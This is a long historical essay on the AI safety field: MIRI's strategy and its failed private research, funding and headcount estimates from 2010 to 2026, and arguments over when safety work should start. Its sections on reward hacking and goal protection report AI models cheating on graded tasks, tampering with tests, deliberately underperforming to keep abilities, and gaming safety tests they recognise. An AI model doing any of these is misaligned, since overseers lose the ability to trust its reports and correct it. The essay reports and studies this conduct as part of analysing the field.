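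Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million on the basis of one expert's enthusiasm, though most of the others it consulted were unconvinced. That is weak support for a grant of this size, but a funder that makes many grants can reasonably include a few that will probably fail if their success would matter enough. Open Philanthropy presented the grant in roughly that way. The grant is not evidence that expert opinion had turned in MIRI's favour.

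### Private research and its failure

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the connections between units to reduce the network's errors. The resulting network can work very well without anybody understanding how. Meanwhile, in 2017, MIRI began looking for another way to build powerful AI, so that people could understand it from the start.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the plan, though not the technical details. The researchers were writing software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and were "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". They called their aim "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares compared it to the history of infinity, a concept that confused the best mathematicians of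 1700 but that an ordinary student can now discuss sensibly. He said that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. He valued it because people could now write down at least one theory of something that had previously baffled them.

This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it makes failure hard to recognise. If a theory doesn't have to help anyone build or test an AI, outsiders must rely on the researchers' own sense that they are less confused.

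MIRI then made its work harder to judge by keeping most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares, for example, said he had solved the original version of the successor problem and that a paper would appear soon, or at least eventually. MIRI feared that a good theory of safe AI might also help people build unsafe AI, much as probability theory had contributed to machine learning. Its researchers also said they thought more freely when they did not have to consider how each idea might be misused before mentioning it to a colleague. MIRI expected to receive fewer useful comments from outsiders and to have more difficulty recruiting staff and raising money.

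Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether they had carried out the plan badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong.

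The statement was about the search for an alternative to gradient descent, not the older agent foundations work, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale and still published in part. In 2020 its researchers produced a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one has considered.

Soares's frankness was unusual for a charity that depended on donations. But because MIRI had kept the work secret, other researchers could learn little from its failure. They knew that a well-funded group had tried to replace gradient descent and given up, but not which approaches it had tried or where each had gone wrong.

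MIRI's funding kept growing, and it had the most money when its leaders had the least idea how to use it for research. It spent over $7.4 million in 2020, more than five times as much as in 2012. According to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million, that April, eight months before MIRI announced the failure. MIRI's income then reached $25.6 million in 2021, partly because of a large cryptocurrency gift from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

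### From research to public argument

In 2018 MIRI said that it was not trying to persuade anyone, because other groups were better at that. It reversed this policy in 2023. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in a strategy update that persuading governments and the public would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood far more about how to make it safe.

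Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that researchers would solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Ordinary people and politicians had also reacted more sensibly to warnings of extinction than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to cause a doomsday.

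Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the same update. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that experimental evidence would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that governments would pass substantial regulation in the following one to three years.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) repeated that communication and policy were its new top priority. The next month, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said more bluntly that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was setting up new teams for this work and had enough money for about two more years.

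Yudkowsky had founded the institute in 2000 to build a superintelligent AI as quickly as possible. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It argues that building such an AI with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, and it calls for an international ban.

MIRI openly lists its changes of strategy and considers them a virtue, since a group should drop a strategy that isn't working. But by the time advanced AI arrived, MIRI had studied AI safety longer than any other organisation, and it was telling governments that nobody knew how to solve the problem. Donors who funded its research in 2014 might find that a discouraging return, unless its years of failure also led MIRI to learn something true about how hard the problem is. Its leaders believe they did, though other researchers working with AI companies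 are more hopeful.

### Reward hacking

The best-confirmed early idea is that AI systems will cheat to score well. Soares and Fallenstein warned of this in 2014, and developers now routinely see milder versions. For example, a coding agent whose work is graded by automatic tests may look up the answers or tamper with the tests.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Even the lowest figure matters for software that people use all day. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says agents meet such opportunities many times a day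 in ordinary work. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of them, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is:

1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%

Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, against 4.1% on Gray Swan's. Grok's figure rose to 78%. The British government's AI safety institute tested five models on hacking exercises and found rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In all three sets of tests, cheating was common and some models did it much more than others.

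The British tests did not show a clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and the institute attributed much of the difference between models to training methods. This result does not fit easily with the early community's expectation that loopholes would become a bigger problem as AI improved. More capable systems may find loopholes that weaker ones miss, but developers can evidently train them to use fewer. Nobody knows whether this will still work when an AI can find loopholes that its developers would not recognise.

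Later researchers mostly found reward hacking for themselves. MIRI's favourite example came from outside the community. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. Anyone who trains AI to maximise a score eventually meets something similar, so engineers would have noticed the problem without MIRI. The early writers did see sooner that it might become dangerous, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* helped to make it a normal research topic. Amodei, who led that paper, had been arguing with Yudkowsky's group about AI for years, so the group had some influence, but it would be hard to show that the discovery depended on it.

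### Protecting goals during training

MIRI deserves more credit for predicting that an AI might try to keep its goals. In 2015, Soares and colleagues argued that if an AI learned that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal, it would have reason to mislead them so that they did not change its goal, although no AI system at the time could have reasoned this way.

A decade later there were some examples. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests in 2025 in which OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly to keep abilities that would help it pursue a long-term goal. GPT-5 did such things less often than an earlier OpenAI model, and how deceptive it was depended a lot on how strongly its instructions stated the goal. The testers had created a situation in which the theory predicts deception, so the results show that a model can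 behave this way, but not how often it would in normal use.

In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. This was closer to the original worry, but the theory had predicted an AI that defends its own goals against its makers, and GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. As Apollo pointed out, the same reasoning could preserve bad goals if a model misunderstood its makers or disagreed with them, but GLM-5.3 had not clearly done either.

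OpenAI has described a related problem. Late in training, some of its models reasoned so elaborately about a test's purpose and which answer it would reward that researchers struggled to tell whether the models believed they were being tested. Sometimes a model correctly recognised a safety test but wrongly concluded that it would be rewarded for following dangerous instructions. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence while it was weak. OpenAI's models were guessing what their examiners wanted and showed no sign of a long-term plan, but the practical difficulty is similar, because good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

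Later researchers did build on the early work here. People had theorised about goal protection for years before any model showed it, and in 2020 researchers at MIRI and people they mentored were asking whether ordinary gradient descent could produce a deceptive AI, so Apollo's testers knew what to look for. Without the theory, somebody would probably still have noticed models doing badly on purpose, but perhaps later, and they might have mistaken it for simple error. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that models learning to evade their monitors had been a "mainly theoretical" problem until recently.

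The observations don't prove that the theory explains them correctly. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories and essays about AIs that resist their makers. A model may reason about protecting its goals partly because its training data, including MIRI's own papers, describes machines protecting theirs. The behaviour would still be dangerous, but developers could perhaps reduce it by changing the training data. That would not work on an agent that protected its goal because doing so was the best way to achieve it.

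### What the early work missed

Above all, MIRI did not foresee that capable AI would learn mostly from human text. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an AI that was asked to cure cancer and kidnapped people for its experiments, because its programmers had failed to write down everything they meant. They suggested that an AI could learn values from examples, but feared that one trained on pictures of happy people might fill the world with smiling puppets. A modern language model can infer that someone who asks for a cancer cure doesn't want kidnappings. It learned this kind of unstated knowledge from billions of sentences, without anyone having to define human values.

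Soares and Fallenstein would reply that an AI can understand a goal without sharing it. People know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway. The models that cheated in 2026 partly support this, since many of them could explain that cheating is wrong. But understanding what people mean was once thought to be a large part of the problem, and it turned out to be much easier than making AI act on it reliably.

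The programme also left out much that matters now. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compared several research agendas and noted that MIRI's did not directly address AI that serves many people with different interests, or how to model human thinking. MIRI's central mathematical problems have also not become part of how companies make AI safe. For example, AI now does much of the work of building its successors, but developers decide whether to trust a new model by testing and monitoring it, not by mathematical proof.

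MIRI was also slow to accept that researchers could learn about safety by experimenting on imperfect AI. This was understandable in 2014, when there was little to experiment on. Soares and Fallenstein thought most of the practical work would have to wait for designs of smarter-than-human systems, and chose theory because they could start it immediately. Their reasoning was weaker by 2016, when Open Philanthropy warned that only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience with machine learning.

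MIRI considered changing direction. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight areas of research on making learning systems do what their operators want. But the next year MIRI put its main effort into trying to replace gradient descent, just as researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were learning to train neural networks on people's judgements. MIRI thought that AI built on existing methods would always be too opaque to make safe, so it saw no point in improving those methods. It may yet be right about superintelligent AI, but most of what researchers know so far about how AI misbehaves has come from studying systems trained by gradient descent, which MIRI had decided not to work on.

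## How many people and how much money: the field's growth from 2010 to 2026

AI safety grew from two main organisations in 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, to more than 100 in 2025, when about 1,100 people worked in the field. In 2026 its largest funder alone expects to commit over $1 billion. No single set of accounts covers the whole period, so this table combines estimates made in different ways.

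| Year | Money | People | What the money figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Under $1.3 million | A few dozen | Full budgets of the two main institutes, including other subjects |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | No count | Spending by all organisations, including companies |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | About 30 technical researchers at most | Same as 2014 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | No count | Same as 2014 |
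| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | No count | Same as 2014 |
| 2019 | About $40 million | No count | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2022 | No total | About 400 | |
| 2023 | About $120 million | No count | Main funders' grants, plus rough estimates for companies and universities |
| 2025 | About $570 million | About 1,100 | Grants by the main funders only |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion (expected) | No full count | Same as 2025 |

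Only the figures for 2014 to 2017 form a consistent series. The totals for 2025 and 2026 measure money that funders promised, some of which grantees will spend years later.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

The early figures come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017), which adds up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If only part of an organisation's work fitted this description, the total includes only an estimate for that part.

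The author also tried to count money in the year it was spent. University money takes months to reach a project, so the author assigned none of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants to 2015, 37% to 2016, 31% to 2017 and the rest to later years.

The estimates of company spending were mostly guesswork. The author asked some researchers how much of their time went to safety, and assumed that a full-time researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including computers and overheads. At the end of 2016, DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four people working full time on safety. MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows.

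The study leaves out researchers who made AI systems more transparent or easier to check for reasons other than safety, and everyone who worked on near-term AI policy. Some of their work may have helped with AI safety, but it would have been very hard to estimate how much. The totals are best read as the size of the AI safety community, not of all the research that might turn out to be useful.

Spending almost doubled in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and a few company researchers took up the subject. It doubled again in 2016, when the Future of Life Institute's grantees started work and DeepMind hired more safety researchers. Work on strategy grew by only about 20% that year. The field then had more than 50 organisations, many of them single university projects.

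Part of this growth in spending came from higher costs per researcher. Several researchers left MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI, and a researcher who moved from a poorly funded charity to a company could add roughly ten times as much to total spending while doing similar work. The author called the 2017 forecast a very loose guess because it depended on how quickly new university centres could hire.

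### Counting people

Stephen McAleese produced the most thorough headcounts. In *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* (2022), he estimated that the equivalent of about 300 full-time workers did technical research and 100 did other work, such as policy. In September 2025, his estimates were about 600 and 500.

McAleese listed every organisation he could find, with the year it started. He then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn pages and publications, and fitted curves to the totals. On those curves, technical staff grew by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. Non-technical staff grew by roughly 30% a year.

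These growth rates are probably too low, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. He estimated that DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff in 2025, so his model also includes 30 in 2010, the year DeepMind started. It had three or four at the end of 2016. His model puts the whole technical field at about 50 people in 2015. A researcher working in the field at the time remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his own estimate was too high. If there were 30 in 2015 and 600 in 2025, technical staff grew by 35% a year and doubled every 2.3 years, compared with every 3.6 years at McAleese's rate.

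McAleese published two versions of the 2025 count, with 604 and 620 active technical FTEs, a small difference for a count that relies on reading team pages. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research competitions, was listed twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese promised to delete one of them. The version with 620 still has both rows, so the lower figure is probably the corrected one. He must have made other changes too, because deleting a row would have lowered the total by 10 or 40, not 16.

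McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth below the 604 he then found. The field may have grown faster than he expected, but he also found organisations that he had missed the first time. One reader noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards and suggested that the latest count might also be 50% to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. He made some of these revisions because he changed his assumption about the size of organisations, so the reader's correction may be too large. But academics complained that the list misses people who work on safety in ordinary university departments.

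The figure for other staff, by contrast, is too high. For example, it includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre's staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI.

### Growth after 2017 and the collapse of FTX

Only rough estimates of spending exist for several years after 2017. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million.

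Open Philanthropy was the main cause of growth in this period, after it changed its mind about AI. Cryptocurrency investors then gave much larger but less regular sums. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million, more than five times what the whole field spent in 2023. Estimates of yearly funding usually leave this gift out because it would hide every other change.

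Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, briefly became one of the field's biggest sources of money. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 and by August had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects. The grants included $5 million for Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. The fund was giving at a faster rate than Open Philanthropy did in 2023, when it gave about $46 million to AI safety over the whole year.

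FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many people who had received money after 11 August had to return it through the bankruptcy process, and the fund may never have paid some of its earlier grants. Researchers who had left jobs or hired staff because of a grant had to find another funder.

The field's total funding seems to have recovered quickly. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives most of his donations, gave AI safety about $30 million, more than half of all it had given to the field since 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month FTX failed, and governments and companies soon began to pay for safety work. The British government announced £100 million for a new AI taskforce in April 2023. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million a year for two years on AI safety research, and leading AI companies started a joint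 fund of $10 million.

Adding the main sources for 2023 gives about $120 million:

- Open Philanthropy: $46 million
- Survival and Flourishing Fund: $30 million
- Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants: $4 million
- safety teams at four AI companies: $32 million, though it could be anywhere from $19 million to $54 million
- universities, mostly with money from the National Science Foundation: $11 million

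This includes some double counting, since Open Philanthropy gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund and paid for part of the National Science Foundation's programme.

McAleese's headcount can't show whether people lost their jobs after FTX failed, because he assumed that organisations never shrink unless they close. Without the duplicate row, his list has 14 technical groups that started in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. This fits a short slowdown, but the numbers are so small that it could easily be chance. The failure probably had a more lasting effect by making the field depend even more on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

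### Grants in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, increased its grants much faster after 2024. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

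Coefficient Giving had two main reasons for spending faster. It thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years, partly because AI agents had become so good at programming. It also expected other rich donors to enter the field and wanted organisations to be ready to use the new donors' money well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving reasoned that money now was worth more than money in two years.

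The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a charity that runs a public platform for grants, lists 13 funders. Their AI safety grants totalled about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to reach $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, making the field less dependent on one funder. Part of that fall comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025.

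The total for 2026 is on the high side for several reasons. The OpenAI Foundation's money also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people, and by November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. The total counts some donations twice because one funder gave to another. Even funds that concentrate on AI also support other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $34 million went to AI.

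Multi-year grants make a bigger difference. Coefficient Giving's 2026 total includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The 2017 study's method would count this money in the years the organisations spend it. If the average 2026 grant pays for two years of work, the total will support a little over $900 million of spending a year.

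Funders now struggle to find enough people to choose grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. According to the post, a new hire would probably distribute more than $30 million in their first year. That is more than the whole field spent from 2014 to 2017. The post is an advertisement, so its figures may be optimistic, but Coefficient Giving also names staff time as the main limit on its work.

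### Growth rates

The study's figures for 2014 and 2017 give a growth rate for the early period. Spending rose from $1.75 million to a forecast $10.5 million, six times as much in three years:

yearly growth = 6<sup>1/3</sup> − 1 ≈ 82%

doubling time = 3 × ln 2 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.2 years, or 14 months

The same method gives these results for later periods.

| Period | What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
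|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | The field's spending | 82% | 14 months |
| 2017–2023 | The field's spending, very roughly | 50% | 20 months |
| 2024–2026 | Coefficient Giving's commitments | At least 144% | 9 months |
| 2015–2025 | Technical staff, starting from 30 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 2022–2025 | All staff, by McAleese's two counts | 40% | 2.1 years |

The growth rate for 2022 to 2025 is probably too high, since McAleese found more organisations the second time. The rate for 2024 to 2026 covers only one funder, but its three figures are for the same kind of work, so they are easier to compare than most.

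*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which collects events from the field's history, shows the field growing at similar times. The collection has almost no events until 2012 or 2013, then a surge from 2015 to 2017 and further growth from 2021 to 2024. Its author warns that the numbers depend on how thoroughly each period was searched, so they are better evidence of when the field grew than of how large it was.

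Funding has grown much faster than staff, partly because of higher salaries and spending on computing. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more money for both, and experiments on large AI models cost far more than the mathematics MIRI was doing in 2014. Much of the money promised in 2026 will also pay people who have not been hired yet.

### Companies, governments and training programmes

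Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the safety staff at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her count as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

McAleese had counted only 85 technical staff at the first three companies six months earlier, including 15 at OpenAI. Six months of hiring can't explain such a large gap, so the two must have counted different jobs. McAleese meant to count people who work full-time on technical safety research or on understanding what happens inside AI models. A company may also use "safety" for the staff who stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. Adding Olson's figure to McAleese's older ones would therefore show a hiring boom that may not have happened.

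Company teams can also shrink. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Some of them moved to other safety jobs, so the field lost fewer people than OpenAI did.

McAleese's 2025 lists include three government bodies that did not exist before 2023: Britain's AI Security Institute (75 FTEs), the European AI Office (50) and the American equivalent (10). His total of 1,100 includes these staff, so they can be compared with those of the other organisations he lists. Contributions of equipment are harder to compare. In October 2026, for example, the chip company Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years.

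Training programmes have expanded faster than the organisations that might hire their graduates. Organisers of research fellowships, which usually last a few months, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier. Many programmes still accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of the people who attended before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but the share is probably lower for less selective programmes. Fellows therefore shouldn't count towards the field's headcount until they find jobs in it.

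Employers mostly want experienced researchers who can supervise others, but the fellowships mostly produce beginners. Funders are paying for more training anyway. Kairos, which supports university groups, has raised two years of funding from Coefficient Giving, totalling $50 million, and BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 small grants by November 2026, mostly to individuals and new projects.

### Compared with AI development

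DeepMind had about 400 employees in 2016, so its three or four safety researchers made up just under 1% of its staff. In 2023 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3,150 employees, of whom between 20 and 80 (0.6% to 2.5%) worked on safety. Olson's 2026 count of safety staff is 3.4% of more than 11,000 people. The share may have risen, but her broader definition of safety work could explain the whole increase. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, and McAleese's count of 15 technical safety staff would be only 0.5% of the 2025 total.

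A comparison of spending gives a similar result. In 2016 DeepMind spent about $138 million on staff, while the AI safety field spent $6.56 million in total, or about 5% as much. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $12.7 billion, based on the revenue of about $4.6 billion and operating loss of $8.06 billion reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). AI safety grants that year were between 4% and 5% of Anthropic's spending.

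Safety funding has therefore grown about as fast as the costs of a single leading AI company. The comparison is imperfect, because DeepMind had costs besides staff and the 2025 grants do not include what companies spend on their own safety teams. Several developers now spend billions of dollars a year, so the industry's total spending has grown faster than any one company's. Outside funding for safety has almost certainly grown more slowly than that total, even though in 2025 it was nearly 90 times the field's whole budget in 2016.

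Companies' own safety spending could change this picture, but they publish little about it. Anthropic's filing for investors gives no figure. The company began publishing how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in one week of July 2026. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capabilities as capabilities work. However, Anthropic chose the week, and nobody has comparable figures for earlier years.

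The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. The company does not say how much of this was for research. If a third was, and 6% of that third went to safety, Anthropic spent about $180 million on computing for safety research in six months, or 27 times what the whole field spent in 2016.

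## Whether starting early was a good use of money: the arguments and a worked estimate

People who ask whether it was sensible to start early may be asking whether anybody should have worked on AI safety in 2010, whether a donor's next dollar should have gone to it, or whether the field should have had large sums. Someone can consistently answer "yes" to the first question, "probably" to the second and "no" to the third. Robin Hanson, the economist who started Overcoming Bias, was one of the most persistent critics of early work on AI safety, but he still thought that a few people should always be doing it. Most of the disagreement is about the next dollar, and the answer there depends on how well early work keeps its value, how fast savings grow and how crowded the field later becomes.

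### Which kinds of work to do first

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord analysed the timing of such work for the Global Priorities Project, a group that shared researchers with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then find that another danger was more urgent, that regulation mattered more than technical research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same work would probably achieve more later, when people could see the threat clearly.

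Ord then gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- Course setting: a movement that is heading in the wrong direction loses less if it finds out sooner.
- Self-improvement: a person who gets a degree early in a career has longer to use it, and an organisation that learns to run itself well benefits in the same way.
- Growth: an hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of other people's work later.
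- Serial depth: some research has to happen in order, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of needed at most a couple of years' head start.

In a recent survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, so Ord expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He therefore thought that research on a specific risk might easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. He accepted that a field needs some early research, because without any it would struggle to raise money, keep its members or interest academics.

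By this reasoning, some of the Singularity Institute's most criticised spending was among its best. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that its staff spent their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books, but these were the activities most likely to bring in other people. But Ord also lists good management among the things to do first, and the institute largely neglected it until 2011.

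In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Ord's colleague Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for doing more technical research straight away. If AI came late, many people would have decades to work on making it safe, but if it came within twenty years, the few people already interested in 2015 would have to do a large share of the work. Extra effort matters more when the total effort is small, so it could make sense to prepare for early AI even if late AI was much more likely.

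Cotton-Barratt put numbers on this by asking researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI that arrived within 20 years with AI that arrived in the 50 years after that. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely, that work aimed at it was 1.5 times as relevant because they could see the problem better, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives the value of research aimed at early AI, relative to research aimed at late AI:

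0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

A second calculation assumed that work matters mainly because it attracts more work, and favoured late AI by about 1.5 to 1. Cotton-Barratt expected the true answer to lie between the two results. The inputs were guesses, and those for how much more work late AI would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times, so using one person's guess instead of another's could reverse the result.

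AI has since improved so quickly that the early scenario looks much more likely than those researchers thought. Cotton-Barratt also suggested that people preparing for it should assume a particular kind of AI would arrive, instead of looking for a theory that covered every kind. In 2015 that advice would probably have led them to study neural networks, which MIRI's main research programme largely avoided.

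### Research before there was anything to study

Also in 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander defended early technical research against readers who agreed that superhuman AI would come but saw no point in worrying about it yet. They argued that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. Advice about AI from 2015, they said, might look just as quaint.

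Alexander replied that researchers were looking for problems that would affect many kinds of AI, not trying to write a program that engineers could insert into an AI in 2075. A system that learns from rewards, for example, has an incentive to seize control of the reward itself. People given a button that activates electrodes in certain parts of their brain do something similar, pressing it thousands of times an hour and losing interest in everything else. A system that multiplies probabilities by payoffs might obey anybody who made a large enough threat, however unlikely.

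He also doubted that later researchers would have enough time. Philosophers had discussed Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the expert survey suggested that AI researchers had about 25 years. They could not rely on tests either, since an AI might behave well only while it was weak.

Alexander himself gave only about a 50% chance that useful research was already possible. His example of rewards was a good one, since developers now often see AI agents cheat on their tasks. But he thought that an AI as intelligent as a dog would not learn to tamper with its own reward, and that even a human-level one might not. Much less capable systems than he expected learned to exploit their rewards, so researchers could study the problem by observing it. The early writers had found a real problem, unlike the imaginary Turing with his locked box, but waiting for better AI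 would have done less harm than Alexander supposed.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson set out his case in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He argued that anyone who wanted to spend money early needed a special reason, because people would know more about AI later and unspent money would grow in the meantime. Yudkowsky's original reason was that a hard takeoff was possible and nobody could predict when it would come, so people had to prepare immediately.

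Hanson accepted that logic but thought such a sudden jump unlikely. Most innovation comes in many small steps, with only an occasional large one, and he saw no sign that AI was different. He therefore expected AI to cause small, visible problems before it could cause enormous ones. He was puzzled that many people in AI safety no longer expected a sudden jump but still thought their work was urgent.

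He also thought that people could do little to control a machine before they had its design. Engineers make a nuclear plant safer by going through the plans and asking what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke. They can't do this with an abstract description of a power source. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson gave the example of a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers. The firm would quickly notice and replace it. He admitted that an AI in charge of an army could do more damage, but pointed out that governments already have ways of preventing coups by human officers.

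Hanson did not think it was time to build a research field either. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 starting a field to study nuclear war. He also argued that early warnings could do harm, because people who hear that a disaster is near and then see nothing happen will ignore the next warning. He compared such warnings to the claims of space enthusiasts, who had been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years.

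Even so, he told AI Impacts that the right amount of effort was never zero, because somebody has to keep checking whether the time has come. He thought a dozen people could be fine and a hundred would probably be enough. In his essay he wrote that he did not mind small groups exploring unlikely scenarios, as long as their budgets were proportionately small.

That allowance was large enough to cover the early field. A few dozen people worked on AI safety in 2010, and the field had at most about 30 technical researchers in 2015. Hanson's main complaint was that people who cared about the long-term future gave too much of their attention to AI, when most of them could do nothing about it. His argument is therefore a much better objection to the field's later growth than to its beginnings.

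### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* that several dangers don't require a sudden jump. Giving an AI the right values may make it more expensive to build and run, so AIs without them could get ahead and stay ahead. AIs might take over the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by ours. They might also become so persuasive that people could no longer trust their own opinions.

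Hanson replied in the comments that even if all this was true, it was tempting to wait, since resources today could become more resources later. Dai pointed out that this applies to money but not to people, because a researcher who takes ten years off does not produce more researchers by waiting. A donor can save, but by the time the warning signs are clear, many other donors will have arrived, and all of them will find it hard to turn money into qualified researchers.

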